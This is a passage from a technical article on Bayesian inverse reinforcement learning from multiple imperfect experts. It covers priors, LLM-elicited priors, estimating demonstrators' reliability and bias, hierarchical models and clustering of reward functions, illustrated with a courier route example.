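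Much of this result comes from the prior. Choi and Kim centre their Gaussian priors on the true rewards, 0.1 and 1, but give them a variance of 1 and restrict rewards to between 0 and 1. Priors that wide are almost flat over this range, and the restriction moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54. The learner therefore starts out expecting the two ends to be about equally good, and at the assumed reliability the demonstrations are too weak to correct this. Given those beliefs, staying at the left end is the best choice.

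Their grid-world results don't settle whether to use the mean or the MAP estimate either. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate lost less value than the mean in all four comparisons. With the uniform prior, it lost less in three and more in the fourth (1.63 against 0.35), and its weights were further from the true ones in all four. Their method climbs towards the nearest peak of the posterior, so it may not find the highest when there are several. The choice between mean and MAP matters most when the experts' evidence leaves the posterior spread out or divided. A learner can check for this by examining the whole posterior before reducing it to one reward function.

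### Who sets the prior, and how to test it

Suppose the firm gives Ra a prior probability of 0.2. The prior log-odds are −1.39, the couriers still contribute +1.5, and the posterior probability of Ra falls from 0.82 to 0.53. A prior of 0.05 would give 0.19, and a prior of 0.8 would give 0.95. Ra remains the more probable reward as long as its prior is above 0.18.

Since each of Ben's choices is worth 0.5, moving the prior from 0.5 to 0.2 has the same effect as almost three more trips by Ben along the main road. Whoever sets the prior therefore has influence comparable to an expert's. The researchers set it in the experiments above. In a firm, the operations manager might set it, or a software supplier might, through a default that nobody has changed. Stating the prior as a number of equivalent demonstrations would let the couriers see how much it counts and object if they disagree.

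Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe the need for a correct prior as an often-mentioned limitation of Bayesian reinforcement learning. They point to PAC-Bayesian methods, which measure how consistent a prior is with the data and can help a learner decide whether to rely on the posterior or on the data alone. At the time, that work was mostly theoretical and concerned ordinary reinforcement learning.

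Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) give a more practical check in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and measure how far the posterior moves. They then do the same with the likelihood, which is roughly like adding or removing data. The learner can reweight its existing samples instead of running the inference again, which is valuable in inverse reinforcement learning because every run involves a lot of planning.

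With the firm's prior of 0.2, powers of 0.5 and 2 have these effects on the probability of Ra:

| | Power 0.5 | Power 1 | Power 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the prior | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Scaling the likelihood | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, which is a sign that the prior and the data conflict. If it were sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, that would mean the demonstrations contain little information.

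The check cannot detect sensitivity to a uniform prior, because a uniform prior stays uniform whatever power it is raised to. Replacing an even prior of 0.5 with 0.2 still changes the answer considerably, so a learner with a uniform prior should also try other priors. Kallioinen and colleagues advise against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings disappear, since that would fit the prior to the data it is supposed to precede. For hierarchical models, they advise scaling only the top-level prior.

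### Priors from language models

Getting priors from people is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) used a Gemini model to turn descriptions of a coin into probability distributions. For someone "quite confident" that the coin was fair, the model returned a prior equivalent to having seen four heads and four tails. After eight heads in ten tosses, the most probable chance of heads was 0.67 under this prior, compared with 0.80 under a uniform prior. The prior had a sensible shape, but its weight of eight tosses was the model's interpretation of "quite confident".

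In *QuickLAP*, a language model marks the features that the user's comment concerns. If the user says to stay away from the cones, the prior becomes wide for the weight on cones and narrow for the other weights, so a swerve of the steering wheel mainly changes the weight on cones. The model also outputs a suggested change in the weights, which enters through a separate likelihood. Abi Nader and colleagues tested the prior on its own. In a simulated robot-arm task it barely helped, with an error of 0.100 against 0.102 for physical corrections alone, while the full method reached 0.044. In a driving task with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.59 with physical corrections alone, 0.30 with the prior alone and 0.08 with the full method, so the prior alone gave more than half of the improvement.

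They say that restricting the marks to the prior avoids double-counting. However, the language model sees the physical correction before it suggests a change, and the update then uses the correction again, so some evidence may still be counted twice. In the robot-arm simulation, leaving the correction out of the update made almost no difference. But with 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had a significantly lower error than the version that left the correction out, so including real users' corrections in the update did help.

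*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty instead of an explicit prior. A language model picks out which of 19 numbers describing a robot's surroundings are relevant to an instruction, and training penalises any reward function that depends on the others. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn from language, and needed up to 4.7 times less data. By Choi and Kim's reasoning, the penalty amounts to a prior. But this prior is not independent of the data either, because the language model uses the demonstrations to clarify vague instructions.

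A language model can also choose the right features but weight them badly. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a starting reward for a simulated walking robot, which the learner then corrected from preference data. The language model identified the three relevant quantities (forward speed, uprightness and torso height) but combined them in a way that rewarded standing still. The learner had to undo this first, and it learned more slowly than with a crude reward for keeping the torso upright. On a different set of tasks, the language model's reward was the best of the three starting points tested.

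Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found a similar pattern in regression, where the unknowns are coefficients instead of rewards. On problems whose formulas they withheld, the language model got the coefficients' signs right and recognised irrelevant variables, but its magnitudes were inaccurate. On 18 outside datasets with 20 observations each, its priors clearly improved predictions on six and made them more than 5% worse on four. Its 95% intervals were also unreliable, containing between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients. It was safer to mix the model's prior with a weak one and let the data determine the weight on each.

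The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from different companies. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.92 count as 1.08 independent ones. A learner that multiplied the 20 priors together would become far too confident. Huang avoids this by using logarithmic pooling.

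Zou and Liu also warn that these priors carry associations from the model's training text, including ones that reflect past discrimination. Comparing the prior with the data won't reveal a bias that both share. If the language model and the instructor at the courier firm had both learned from the same guidebook, the couriers' demonstrations would seem to confirm the prior when both were only repeating the guidebook.

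## Estimating how reliable each expert is

Ana's two choices outweighed Ben's five only because the learner knew that Ana was the more reliable courier, but learners rarely know which expert is more reliable. Bajgar and colleagues write that most current Bayesian methods need the designer to specify α, and they leave estimating it to future work. They trained their own method on four simulated experts, using four different values of α for each. The effect of a wrong value depended on both the size of the error and the number of demonstrations.

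*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard method in which all experts share one reward and the designer fixes each expert's reliability, α, before fitting, for example from a declared level of suboptimality. The alternative is to infer the reliabilities and the reward from the same behaviour.

### What behaviour reveals about reliability

In the exponential choice rule, α only appears multiplied by a Q-value. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, so an expert with α = 2 and reward function R behaves the same as an expert with α = 1 and reward function 2R. If Ana takes the canal path on 88% of mornings, the learner can infer that her α times the gap in Q-value between the two routes is about 2, but not how much of that product comes from her reliability and how much from the size of the gap.

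A second expert with the same reward function helps, because the gap is then the same for both. If Ben takes the canal path on 62% of mornings, his α times the gap is 0.5, so Ana is four times as reliable as he is, whatever the gap. The overall scale still has to be set by convention. The learner can set one expert's α to 1, or it can fix the size of the rewards, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do by making the rewards of all states add up to one.

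Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove the same result for people who compare pairs of items. If everyone compares the same pair, their estimated reliabilities are all on the same scale. In a simulation with true reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Freedman and colleagues describe this as accurate, but the estimates could only distinguish a careful person from a random one, not measure either's reliability precisely.

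If the learner knows the gap, it can also calculate α itself. A firm could give its couriers a practice task with a known reward and find the α that best fits their choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this for simulated people by finding the α whose choice probabilities are closest to the person's actual policy. This is easy to compute because α is the only unknown. The estimate applies to real deliveries only if the couriers are as careful there as in the practice task.

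The comparison between Ana and Ben assumes that they share a reward. If Ben were as careful as Ana but the difference in reward between the routes were only a quarter as large for him, he would make the same choices he makes now, and the learner would wrongly infer that he is unreliable.

### Averaging over unknown reliabilities

A Bayesian learner can put a prior on each expert's α and average the likelihood over that prior, as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's algorithm does. They use a gamma prior, from a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, and also infer its parameters.

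Suppose the learner knows only that each courier's α is either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. Ana again takes the canal path twice and Ben takes the main road five times.

| | Learner knows that Ana has α = 2 and Ben α = 0.5 | Learner does not know who has which α |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's evidence for Ra | +4 | +2.0 |
| Ben's evidence for Ra | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| Total | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| Probability of Ra | 0.82 | 0.08 |

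The conclusion reverses, and the learner also misjudges which courier is more reliable. It assigns a 78% probability to Ben having the higher α, and only 14% to Ana. If the canal path were better, a courier with α = 0.5 would choose the main road five times in a row less than 1% of the time. The learner therefore assigns more probability to Ben being reliable and the main road being better.

Longer recordings would correct the mistake, because Ben would eventually take the canal path on most mornings. They would not help if he took the main road out of habit, because a habit produces consistent choices and this model treats consistency as a sign of reliability.

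### A prior on lost value

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the exponential rule "rather awkward and hard to justify" and propose a prior on how far the expert's policy is from optimal. Such a prior is easier to set. For example, a manager might be able to estimate that couriers usually lose about ten minutes a day compared with the best possible routes, but would struggle to estimate their α.

The learner first estimates the expert's policy from the demonstrations, without considering any reward function. For each candidate reward function, it calculates how much value this policy loses compared with the optimal policy, from the starting state where the loss is greatest. The prior gives a probability to each possible limit ε on that loss. For a given ε, the learner keeps the reward functions under which the loss is below ε and divides the probability among them. Finally, it averages over ε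 and over the policies consistent with the demonstrations.

Suppose a courier takes the canal path 80% of the time. Her average loss is 0.2 if Ra is true and 0.8 if Rb is true, and the learner allows only rewards for which this loss is at most ε. Let ε have an exponential prior with a mean of 0.2. There is a 35% chance that ε lies between 0.2 and 0.8, which allows only Ra, and a 2% chance that it exceeds 0.8, which allows both. Values below 0.2 allow neither, so the learner discards them and rescales the remaining probabilities. Ra then has a probability of about 0.975.

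The method gives higher probability to reward functions under which the choice of behaviour makes little difference. If the learner adds a third candidate under which both routes are equally good, any behaviour is optimal under that candidate, and it gets a probability of 0.81. The learner therefore has to give such candidates initial weights low enough to offset this effect.

In tests on a five-state chain with plenty of data, this method consistently outperformed copying the expert, while sampling with the exponential rule converged slowly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf attribute the difference to sampling policies directly from what the data support. The designer still has to choose the mean of the prior on ε, but it is at least in units of reward.

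### Fitting bias and reliability together

Reliability describes random error, but an expert can also be biased. For example, a courier might overestimate the penalty for late deliveries and so take risks with the parcels. Two related methods estimate each expert's quality from unlabelled demonstrations, and the second accounts for bias.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, introduced the first, ILEED. It learns a policy instead of a reward function. It assumes that an expert follows the optimal policy with some probability, which is their expertise in that state, and otherwise picks an action at random. The idea comes from methods, dating back to 1979, for estimating the error rates of people who label data. ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames, with an average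 improvement of 7%.

ILEED has its own ambiguity, because different combinations of optimal policy and expertise can fit the same demonstrations. If every courier takes the canal path 70% of the time, the optimal policy may be to take it 70% of the time, with every courier following that policy perfectly. The optimal policy may also be to always take the canal path, with each courier having an expertise of 0.4. Each courier would then follow the policy 40% of the time and otherwise choose randomly between two routes, which also gives 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can rule out the wrong explanation if it is given the skills each state requires and these overlap enough between states.

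The second method, IRLEED, infers a reward function. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe each situation by a list of features, such as minutes of delay and damaged parcels. The shared reward function is a list of weights θ (theta) on these features. Expert i acts on the weights θ + εi, where εi now stands for the expert's bias, and has a reliability αi:

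P(a | s) ∝ exp(αi Q(s, a; θ + εi))

IRLEED looks for the values of θ, εi and αi that make the demonstrations most probable. It starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The direction of each step for the shared weights is:

step for θ = Σ αi × (features observed for expert i − features predicted for expert i)

If Ana's deliveries score higher on parcel safety than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on safety. Her α of 2 gives her four times as much influence as Ben, whose α is 0.5. If she scores 3 above the prediction and he scores 4 below it, the weighted sum is 2 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the weight still goes up. The learner updates each expert's bias by the same rule, but uses only that expert's difference from the prediction. It raises αi when expert i earns more reward than predicted, measured by that expert's own view of the reward, and lowers it when the expert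 earns less.

Beliaev and Pedarsani compare this with maximum entropy inference, which treats all the demonstrations as the work of one expert. They prove that if every expert supplies the same number of demonstrations, maximum entropy inference learns a policy that is only as good as the average expert.

They tested both methods in gridworlds with 121 combinations of 11 reliability levels and 11 bias levels. They ran each combination 100 times, with five simulated experts supplying 40 demonstrations each. IRLEED's policies scored 30.3% higher on average than the other method's. The advantage was greatest when the experts had large biases and made few random errors. However, the simulated experts followed exactly the model that IRLEED assumes.

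In the simulated Lunar Lander task, with three experts who were each biased and noisy, IRLEED's policy scored 1.28 times as much as the best expert. Inverse soft Q-learning, the method IRLEED extends, scored 0.68 times as much as the best expert.

In their Atari experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined demonstrations by a trained program with recordings of people playing the same games in a web browser, where the colours and frame rate were different.

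| Average score after training on both sources | Space Invaders | Qbert |
|---|---|---|
| ILEED | 802 | 5,511 |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | 755 | 8,182 |
| IRLEED | 910 | 9,336 |

On average, IRLEED scored 17% higher than inverse soft Q-learning and 41% higher than ILEED. But this hardly tested how well IRLEED estimates skill, because the people had scored higher than the program in both games. All three methods did badly when they learned from the human recordings alone, which Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute to the mismatch in format. IRLEED therefore mainly had to correct for how the games were recorded.

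### The shared reward is the centre of the group

The gridworlds were the only experiments in which Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the inferred reward function as well as the policy. They acknowledge that the true reward is not the only one that maximises the likelihood. The proof takes a few lines. Choose any list of weights c, add it to the shared reward and subtract it from every bias:

θ′ = θ + c and εi′ = εi − c

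Every expert then acts on θ′ + εi′ = θ + c + εi − c = θ + εi, as before. The reliabilities are also unchanged, so every choice has the same probability and the likelihood is identical. Since c can be anything, the demonstrations contain no information about how much of the experts' rewards is shared and how much is bias. The learner could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everything to bias.

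To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalize the squares of the biases, because they assume that each expert's reward differs only slightly from the common one. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a Gaussian prior on the biases with a mean of zero. The likelihood is the same for every c, so only the penalty distinguishes between the possible shared rewards. It is smallest when the biases average zero, which makes the "true" reward the mean of the experts' individual rewards.

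Suppose three couriers act as if the weights on parcel safety were 1, 2 and 6. Penalizing squared deviations from the shared weight gives the mean, 3. Penalizing absolute deviations, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, gives the median, 2. More recordings of the same couriers would make the estimates of their individual weights more precise, but would not show whether 2 or 3 is the right summary. If the whole group undervalues safety, the inferred reward will also give it too little weight.

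The penalty also requires a fixed scale. Halving all the rewards and biases while doubling every α leaves the likelihood unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the learner could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small.

In the gridworlds, the experts' biases came from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the true reward was close to the centre of the group. In a real group, the learner needs outside information to justify assuming a mean of zero, or to replace that assumption. For instance, if it knew that one courier had no bias, it could fix that courier's bias at zero and measure the others' biases relative to it.

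### When dissent looks like noise

A learner that doesn't model bias avoids this problem but must attribute every disagreement to unreliability. Suppose Cara and Dan each take the canal path on nine mornings out of ten, and Eva takes it on two out of ten. The learner assumes that all three share a reward function and that no α is below zero. Under these assumptions, an expert may choose at random but cannot consistently prefer the worse route.

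| | Cara and Dan | Eva | Probability of all 30 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path is better | Take it 90% of the time | α = 0, takes it 50% of the time | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Main road is better | α = 0, take the canal path 50% of the time | Takes the canal path 20% of the time | 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first explanation is better by about 230 to 1. The learner concludes that the canal path is better and that Eva chooses at random, so her choices don't affect its estimate of the reward. But Eva took the main road eight times out of ten, so she may prefer it or know something about the canal path that the others don't.

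If the learner fitted a separate reward function to Eva, her choices would be 6.9 times as probable as under random choice. Ten mornings therefore give only weak evidence that she has a preference. If she took the canal path on 20 mornings out of 100, the ratio would be more than 200 million to one. A learner that assumes a shared reward and α ≥ 0 would still estimate her α as zero, because that is the closest it can get to her behaviour. Refitting the model with a separate reward is therefore worthwhile for any expert whose estimated α is close to zero.

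The learner doesn't always treat the larger group as reliable. If Eva supplies those 100 mornings while Cara and Dan supply ten each, the second explanation is better by about 150,000 to 1, and the learner treats Cara and Dan as random.

IRLEED can explain Eva's choices as a bias, but it penalizes the bias and not a lower α. If the penalty is strong enough, IRLEED also treats her choices as noise.

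Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system that chooses whom to consult might then rarely ask certain groups and miss important perspectives. They suggest auditing the estimates for demographic bias and setting fairness constraints on who gets asked. Eva's case shows that a group can be excluded in this way just because it has different aims and supplies less data, even if no one is careless.

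### Telling good behaviour from bad

If α could be negative, the learner could accurately describe Eva as someone who reliably picks the worse route. But flipping the signs of the reward function and every α would then leave the likelihood unchanged, so the learner could no longer tell which route was better.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) also had to estimate each expert's reliability for LEOS-IL, their method in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They criticise ILEED for assuming that bad behaviour is random, since real mistakes often follow a pattern. In their model, each recorded action comes from either an optimal policy or a suboptimal one, and all experts share both policies. The experts differ only in the proportion of their actions that comes from the optimal policy.

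LEOS-IL begins by training a classifier to guess which expert took each recorded action. Suppose 90% of one expert's actions are optimal and 10% of another's, and both supply equal amounts of data. An optimal action then has a 90% chance of coming from the first expert, and a suboptimal one has a 10% chance. The guesses separate the two kinds of action without any optimality labels. The method alternates between scoring the actions and estimating the share of each expert's actions that are optimal. It starts again if all the shares are nearly equal, because it can only work when the experts differ.

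This procedure sorts actions into two groups but does not identify which group is optimal. Swapping the groups turns a share of 0.9 into 0.1 and fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues therefore ask a human expert to check five of the labels, and reverse all the labels if most of those five are wrong. A single check worked about as well, but the person's answer to it then determines which behaviour the system will imitate.

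In tests on simulated robots, the method estimated the share of each expert's actions that were optimal. With six experts whose shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, its errors were below 0.004. On a four-legged robot it scored 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,744 for the best competing method that was not given labels for the optimal actions. When all the shares were between 0.05 and 0.15, it overestimated them by about 0.03 to 0.13, but later training corrected many of the wrong labels and the robot still scored 5,932.

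However, this later training also depended on outside information. Pan and colleagues specified what fraction of the actions to treat as optimal, using the true average. When the true fraction was 0.1 and they set it to 0.2, the score fell from 5,932 to 1,757. Setting it too low did much less harm.

### The most informative expert

A learner that knows how reliable its experts are can still learn things from the less reliable ones that the best expert's behaviour doesn't show. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give an example with three actions in which a perfect expert always takes the best one, so its behaviour doesn't show that one of the remaining two is far worse than the other. Less skilled people who take those actions can reveal the difference, provided that the learner knows how well each of them does. Castro and colleagues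 supply this information as a ranking. They ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by the proportion of the day each spent without a passenger.

Mistakes are informative even without a ranking. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) consider people who compare pairs of items. Someone who is not perfectly reliable sometimes confuses items of similar value, and how often they do so shows how close the values are.

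There is a standard measure of how much one choice reveals about the gap between two options, known as Fisher information. For the exponential rule it is α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the better option. After n choices, the variance of a good estimate of the gap is roughly 1 divided by n times this number. If the true gap is 1, the values are:

| α | Chance of choosing the better option | Information about the gap |
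|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The most informative expert here is wrong about 8% of the time. An expert with α = 10 would need to make almost a hundred times as many choices for the learner to estimate the gap equally well. But the learner can estimate the gap only if it already knows α, because a 92% success rate could mean a gap of 1 and an α of 2.4, or a gap of 2.4 and an α of 1.

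Barnett and colleagues turned this into a method for choosing whom to ask. Before each question, the learner calculates the expected accuracy of its reward estimate after an answer from each person, then asks the person for whom it is highest. They tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 people whose known α values ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the learner estimated the reward more accurately than learners that always asked the most reliable person or chose someone at random. It tended to choose reliable people at first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable people later, to learn how much better they were. The method assumes that everyone shares one reward function, and Barnett and colleagues leave differences in taste to future work.

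Freedman and colleagues extended the idea to a learner that must also decide when to stop asking and act. In their main example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. The professors have α values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 1,000 steps, the method earned more reward and estimated the relevance of each type of paper more accurately than systems that asked questions only during a fixed initial period. When it couldn't choose which professor to ask, it usually failed to find the best conference.

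Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with α = 0.01 can be more informative than the one with α = 50, because his mistakes give information about the size of the gap in value between types of paper. This is true in principle, but the effect is tiny at these values. The professor with α = 0.01 would prefer the better type of paper 50.75% of the time if the gap were 3, and 50.25% if it were 1. It would take about 10,000 answers for the random error in the observed frequency to shrink to the size of that difference. Most of the gain from choosing a professor therefore probably came from avoiding the two whose answers were close to random.

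## Models in which experts want different things

Eva took the main road on eight mornings out of ten, and a learner that assumed one shared reward had to treat her choices as random. If each expert can have a separate reward function, the learner can conclude instead that Eva prefers the main road. But the same data must then determine many more unknowns. If a firm records ten mornings from each of a hundred couriers, the learner has a thousand mornings for estimating a shared reward but only ten for estimating Eva's. Models with separate rewards therefore assume that the experts have something in common, so that one expert's behaviour is still evidence about another's reward.

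### The hierarchical model

The multitask model of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf has three levels. At the bottom are each demonstration's own reward function and reliability. In the middle, a group distribution G describes which rewards and reliabilities are common among the experts. The learner doesn't know G either, so at the top it needs a prior over possible group distributions, which statisticians call a hyperprior. Together, the levels give this posterior:

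P(G, R1, α1, …, Rn, αn | D1, …, Dn) ∝ P(G) × P(R1, α1 | G) × P(D1 | R1, α1) × … × P(Rn, αn | G) × P(Dn | Rn, αn)

The hyperprior P(G) appears once, like the prior in the pooled posterior. Each expert then contributes one factor for how typical their reward and reliability are of the group, and another for how well these explain their behaviour.

The learner can learn about one expert from another only because it is uncertain about G. If it knew exactly how preferences vary among couriers, it would learn nothing about Ben from Ana's deliveries. Since it doesn't, seeing Ana, Cara and Dan all protect their parcels raises the probability that couriers in general do so, and therefore that Ben does.

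The model gives each demonstration its own reward function. The demonstrations can come from one person doing several tasks or from several people doing the same task with different preferences. If one person supplies five demonstrations, the model has five reward functions for that person, unless the learner first joins the recordings.

Separate rewards also bring back the ambiguity between an expert's reliability and the size of the rewards. Making each expert's rewards add up to one doesn't remove it. For example, rewards of 1 for the canal path and 0 for the main road with an α of 2 fit Ana's choices exactly as well as rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 with an α of 10. Only the group distribution can make one explanation more probable than the other.

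### Drawing estimates towards the group mean

Suppose each courier's reward includes a weight on parcel safety. Across the firm, these weights follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a variance of τ² (tau squared). One day of deliveries gives an estimate of a courier's weight with an error variance of 4, and n days reduce this to 4/n. The best estimate for one courier is then a weighted average:

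estimate = k × (estimate from her own deliveries) + (1 − k) × (group mean), where k = τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

Gina is a new courier whose own deliveries suggest a weight of 5, however many days the learner watches her.

| Days of deliveries | Estimate if couriers differ little (τ² = 1) | Estimate if couriers differ more (τ² = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

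Statisticians call this effect shrinkage. With one day of data and τ² = 1, it cuts the average squared error across the firm from 4 to 0.8. But if a courier's true weight is below about 0.55 or above 5.45, the estimate will on average be worse than one from her own deliveries alone. If the bell curve is accurate, only about one courier in 70 is that unusual, though the method makes those few look more typical than they are.

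The learner also has to estimate the group's mean and spread from the same deliveries, and the spread is harder to estimate. One-day estimates vary partly because couriers differ and partly because of error. If their total variance is 5 and error accounts for 4, real differences account for 1. The standard error of that 1 is about 5 with three couriers, and still about 1 with 51 couriers. In a small group with short recordings, how strongly the estimates are pulled towards the mean therefore depends mostly on the hyperprior.

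### Tests on simulated tasks and moral dilemmas

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their model on randomly generated decision problems. They drew a group distribution, then drew a separate reward function from it for each task. The learner received one 50-step demonstration per task from a simulated expert whose reliability was between 2 and 8. They measured how much value the learner would lose on each task by following its inferred policy, and averaged the results over about 100 runs. The methods they compared included their earlier single-reward model, from *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011).

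With 20 tasks, the single-reward model could already find better policies than the demonstrators', and the hierarchical model did clearly better still. With the reliability fixed at 8, the hierarchical model improved as tasks were added, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. Each new demonstration came from a different reward function, so it gave the hierarchical model more information about the group but pulled the single-reward estimate in another direction. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the simulated tasks came from the kind of hierarchy it assumes.

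*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses real people's answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. In the paper's model, the value of each outcome is a weighted sum of features, such as how many of the people saved are elderly or are doctors. Each decision has only one step, so these values replace Q-values in the exponential choice rule, with α = 1. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution around a group norm. The model also learns which weights are correlated. For example, people who put a high weight on saving infants may also put a high weight on saving pregnant women, so a person's answer about one is evidence about their weight on the other.

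Each visitor in the data had judged 13 dilemmas. Kim and colleagues trained the model on the first eight and predicted the other five, for groups of 4 to 128 people. Eight either-or answers are far too few to determine 18 weights. When they inferred each person's weights separately, accuracy stayed the same regardless of group size. The hierarchical model's accuracy rose consistently with group size. A model with one set of weights for everybody also improved, but it was less accurate than the hierarchical model. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the hierarchical model's individual weights.

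They also found that 1,727 American visitors took longer to answer the dilemmas where the model put the probability of swerving close to 50%. This is useful support for the model, which had not used response times. But good predictions do not establish that the group has a single norm. Kim and colleagues treated randomly chosen visitors as one group. If those visitors had belonged to two opposing camps, the inferred norm could have fallen between them.

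### Sorting demonstrations by intention

If half the couriers put a weight of 1 on parcel safety and the other half a weight of 9, the mean is 5, which is no courier's weight. A learner that models the weights with a bell curve will still start from an estimate of 5 for every new courier. Clustering methods instead assume that there are a few types of expert, each with its own reward function.

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method in which the designer chooses the number of types, K. The learner starts with a random reward function for each type. It then alternates between calculating the probability that each demonstration came from each type and refitting each type's reward function to all the demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities. This is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard technique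 for data with missing labels.

Suppose the learner has found that two thirds of couriers take the canal path on 90% of mornings, as Cara and Dan do, and that one third take it on 20%, as Eva does. If a new courier takes the main road on her first morning, the probability that she is of Eva's type rises from 33% to 80%. If she takes the canal path, the probability falls to 10%.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with puddles. One expert always walked around the puddles and the other ignored them. The learner had to sort 12 unlabelled demonstrations into five types, although there were only two. It found two distinct policies and three copies, so setting K too high did little harm here. Some routes would have suited either expert, and the method divided these between types.

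In a driving simulator, a person imitated four driving styles, and the learner then had to drive on behalf of a new driver who had one of those styles. It did better when it grouped the recordings into clusters than when it learned only from the new driver's recording or pooled all the recordings. It chose actions using the average of the clusters' reward functions, weighted by the probability that the new driver belonged to each cluster. Acting on this average maximises the driver's expected reward if the driver belongs to one of the known clusters.

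*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removes the need to choose K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of clusters. Before the learner looks at a demonstration's contents, the probability that it belongs to an existing cluster is proportional to the number of demonstrations already there, and the probability that it starts a new cluster is proportional to a constant κ (kappa). If there are clusters of six and three demonstrations and κ = 1, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. The learner then multiplies each probability by the probability of the demonstration under that cluster's reward function and rescales the results to sum to 1. A new demonstration can therefore be assigned a reward function unlike any of the others, which the fixed-K method does not allow.

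In one experiment, the learner received three short recordings from each of three simulated drivers with different styles. The table shows the average value lost by following the inferred reward.

| Method | Loss for the recorded drivers | Loss for a new recording |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each recording | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| EM with K = 3 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
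| Dirichlet process, uniform prior on rewards | 0.35 | 0.32 |

When given the correct number of types, EM did far worse than not clustering at all. It tended to settle on a poor grouping that no small change could improve, and extra clusters made it easier to recover. Clustering also needs enough data. In a grid world with three reward functions, neither clustering method was much better than inferring each expert's reward separately with only a few demonstrations per expert.

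The groups do not have to match individual people. Choi and Kim recorded four styles of play in a Mario Bros. game, three times each. Their method grouped one of the coin collector's games with the all-round expert's and split the enemy killer's games between two clusters. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) clustered students' demonstrations from a tutoring program. Its predictions of how students chose to work on each problem were better than those of methods that assumed one reward for everyone. A later version, which let the reward change partway through a demonstration, did better on this and three clinical datasets than methods that kept the reward fixed, so a "type" may be a phase that many people go through.

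Clustering can only separate rewards that lead to different behaviour. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's model and tested it on a grid of coloured objects. With κ = 5 and 20 demonstrations, the prior implies about eight clusters on average, but the learner found the correct two and assigned every demonstration to the right one. With three types of expert, it sorted the demonstrations much less accurately, scoring 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The default grid contained no blue objects, so the experts meant to like blue and dislike red only avoided red. A grid with all three relevant colours did not help, because the paths of two types still overlapped too much.

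Sorting the experts correctly doesn't guarantee correct rewards. In the test with two types, Katupilla and Lakshminath report an average distance of 1.36 between the true and inferred weights, after scaling each set to a length of one. Two unrelated (perpendicular) sets of weights would be 1.41 apart. By this measure, the inferred rewards had little in common with the true ones, although Katupilla and Lakshminath describe the important weights as accurately recovered.

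### Shared constraints and personal preferences

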